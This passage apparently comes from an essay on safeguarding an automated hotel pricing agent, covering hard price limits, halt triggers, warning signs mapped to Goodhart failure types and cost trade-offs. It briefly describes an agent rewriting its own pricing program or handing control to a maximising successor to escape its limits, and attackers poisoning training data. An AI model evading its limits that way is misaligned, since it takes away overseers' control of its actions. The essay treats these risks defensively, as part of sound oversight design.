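The booking system should reject any price that breaks the limits. Written instructions alone are weaker, since a capable agent might rewrite its own pricing program or hand the job to another one. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent using quantilisation has no special reason to build the same caution into its successor. MIRI is more hopeful, because handing control to a maximiser would count as bizarre if the trusted set reflected what people normally do. A check in the booking system works in either case. It would also restrain managers, such as those at Zillow who allegedly overrode the company's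 program to buy more homes.

Before launch, the group should try to game its own rules. Manheim calls this "pre-gaming" and recommends it along with regular reviews, because a measure that works at first can fail as behaviour changes. The group could pay a second agent to act as a rival or a dishonest guest. This won't find every weakness, but it would probably expose a trick like the midnight price quickly.

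### What triggers a halt, and who decides

Approving every price by hand would defeat the purpose of the agent. If it reprices 1,000 types of room every hour and a person spends ten seconds on each decision, the group needs 67 hours of work a day. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, argues more generally that people are too slow to supervise every decision such systems make. He proposes that people set limits within which the system can act freely, and that software alert them to unusual changes. People can then revise the limits at their own speed. He described this as a stopgap that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet built.

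*ClinGuard* (2026), a design for software that coordinates patient care, includes a similar mechanism. Depending on its level of freedom, the software can draft actions without carrying them out, act with a person's approval, or handle defined low-risk tasks alone. After warning signs such as near-misses, it automatically drops down a level and sends the remaining work to people. A pricing agent could likewise fall back to a price that a manager has already approved.

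The group can choose warning signs that also suggest a diagnosis.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Officials declare an emergency | Extremal | Apply the legal limit at once |
| Prices stay at the edge of the trusted range | Extremal, or two programs reacting to each other | Hold the price and call a manager |
| Winning prices keep earning less than forecast | Regressional | Retest the winners and shrink forecasts more |
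| Forecasts are accurate, but a random group on the old prices earns more | Causal | Go back to the old prices and run more random tests |
| A shortage disappears as soon as the price rises | Adversarial | Stop learning from the suspicious data and investigate |

The last response comes from Manheim's example of a program that bans propaganda accounts. An attacker could feed it misleading cases until it banned the wrong people. He suggests that the program either stop for review or leave the suspicious cases out of its training data in the meantime. Uber describes a similar review process for drivers who fake their location. Software flags a car that seems to jump across the city, a review team receives an explanation, and the driver can submit evidence. Uber doesn't give an error rate, so it is hard to judge how well this works.

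A rival that knows the warning signs could trigger them on purpose. It might flood the hotel's website with searches on a busy night to freeze the price, then sell its own rooms for more. The group should therefore keep the exact thresholds secret from outsiders but let auditors see them.

Neither the agent nor a manager whose bonus depends on this month's revenue should decide whether conditions are abnormal. Any warning sign or duty manager should be able to start a halt, but only a named person without such a bonus should be able to end one. Manheim notes that an industry body or a regulator could also set the limits. An official declaration is a useful trigger because the firm can't dispute it, but it often comes late. Uber took nearly an hour to suspend surge pricing after the London Bridge attack began, so an automatic halt followed by human review would be safer than waiting for a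 person to notice.

HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) says firms should act quickly when an agent's behaviour may break the law, particularly if the agent deals with many people or vulnerable people. A halt also needs a review within hours, so that it doesn't last for months like the Las Vegas ban on surge pricing.

### Whether a firm can afford every layer

False alarms cost little if the approved price is sensible. Suppose daily demand is 110 minus the price in dollars. The best price is $55, which brings in $3,025 a day. A false alarm that returns the price to the approved $50 reduces that to $3,000, a loss of $25 for the day. Los Angeles is seeking up to $2,500 for each violation in its case against Airbnb, so avoiding one maximum penalty would cover 100 false alarms. The staff time is also manageable. If 1 per cent of the 1,000 room types set off a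 false alarm each day and each takes 15 minutes to review, staff would spend two and a half hours a day on them.

Random experiments are more expensive for a small firm. In the earlier example, a good estimate of elasticity cost a shop about four days' revenue, or 10,000. A chain with 1,000 similar products that share the same slope of demand can spread the test across them for 10 each. A single candle shop may do better to start from its past prices and change them slowly.

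Safeguards can also interfere with each other or overlap. A tight cap leaves less room for random tests, and a program that both shrinks its estimates and picks from the top 10 per cent takes on the drawbacks of both methods for some of the same protection. Manheim recommends spending on the design of a measure in proportion to its importance, its potential effects and the likelihood that people will manipulate it. For most firms, this means starting with legal limits, a trusted range and shrinkage, which cost little, then retesting the winners, and then running random tests on the products that earn the most.

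Redesigning incentives is usually the hardest step, because it changes what other people receive and they may respond in new ways. The lunchbox shop can leave it until last, since no single customer can move its price much. A ride-hailing company has to do it first, because its drivers can change the price by switching off their phones.
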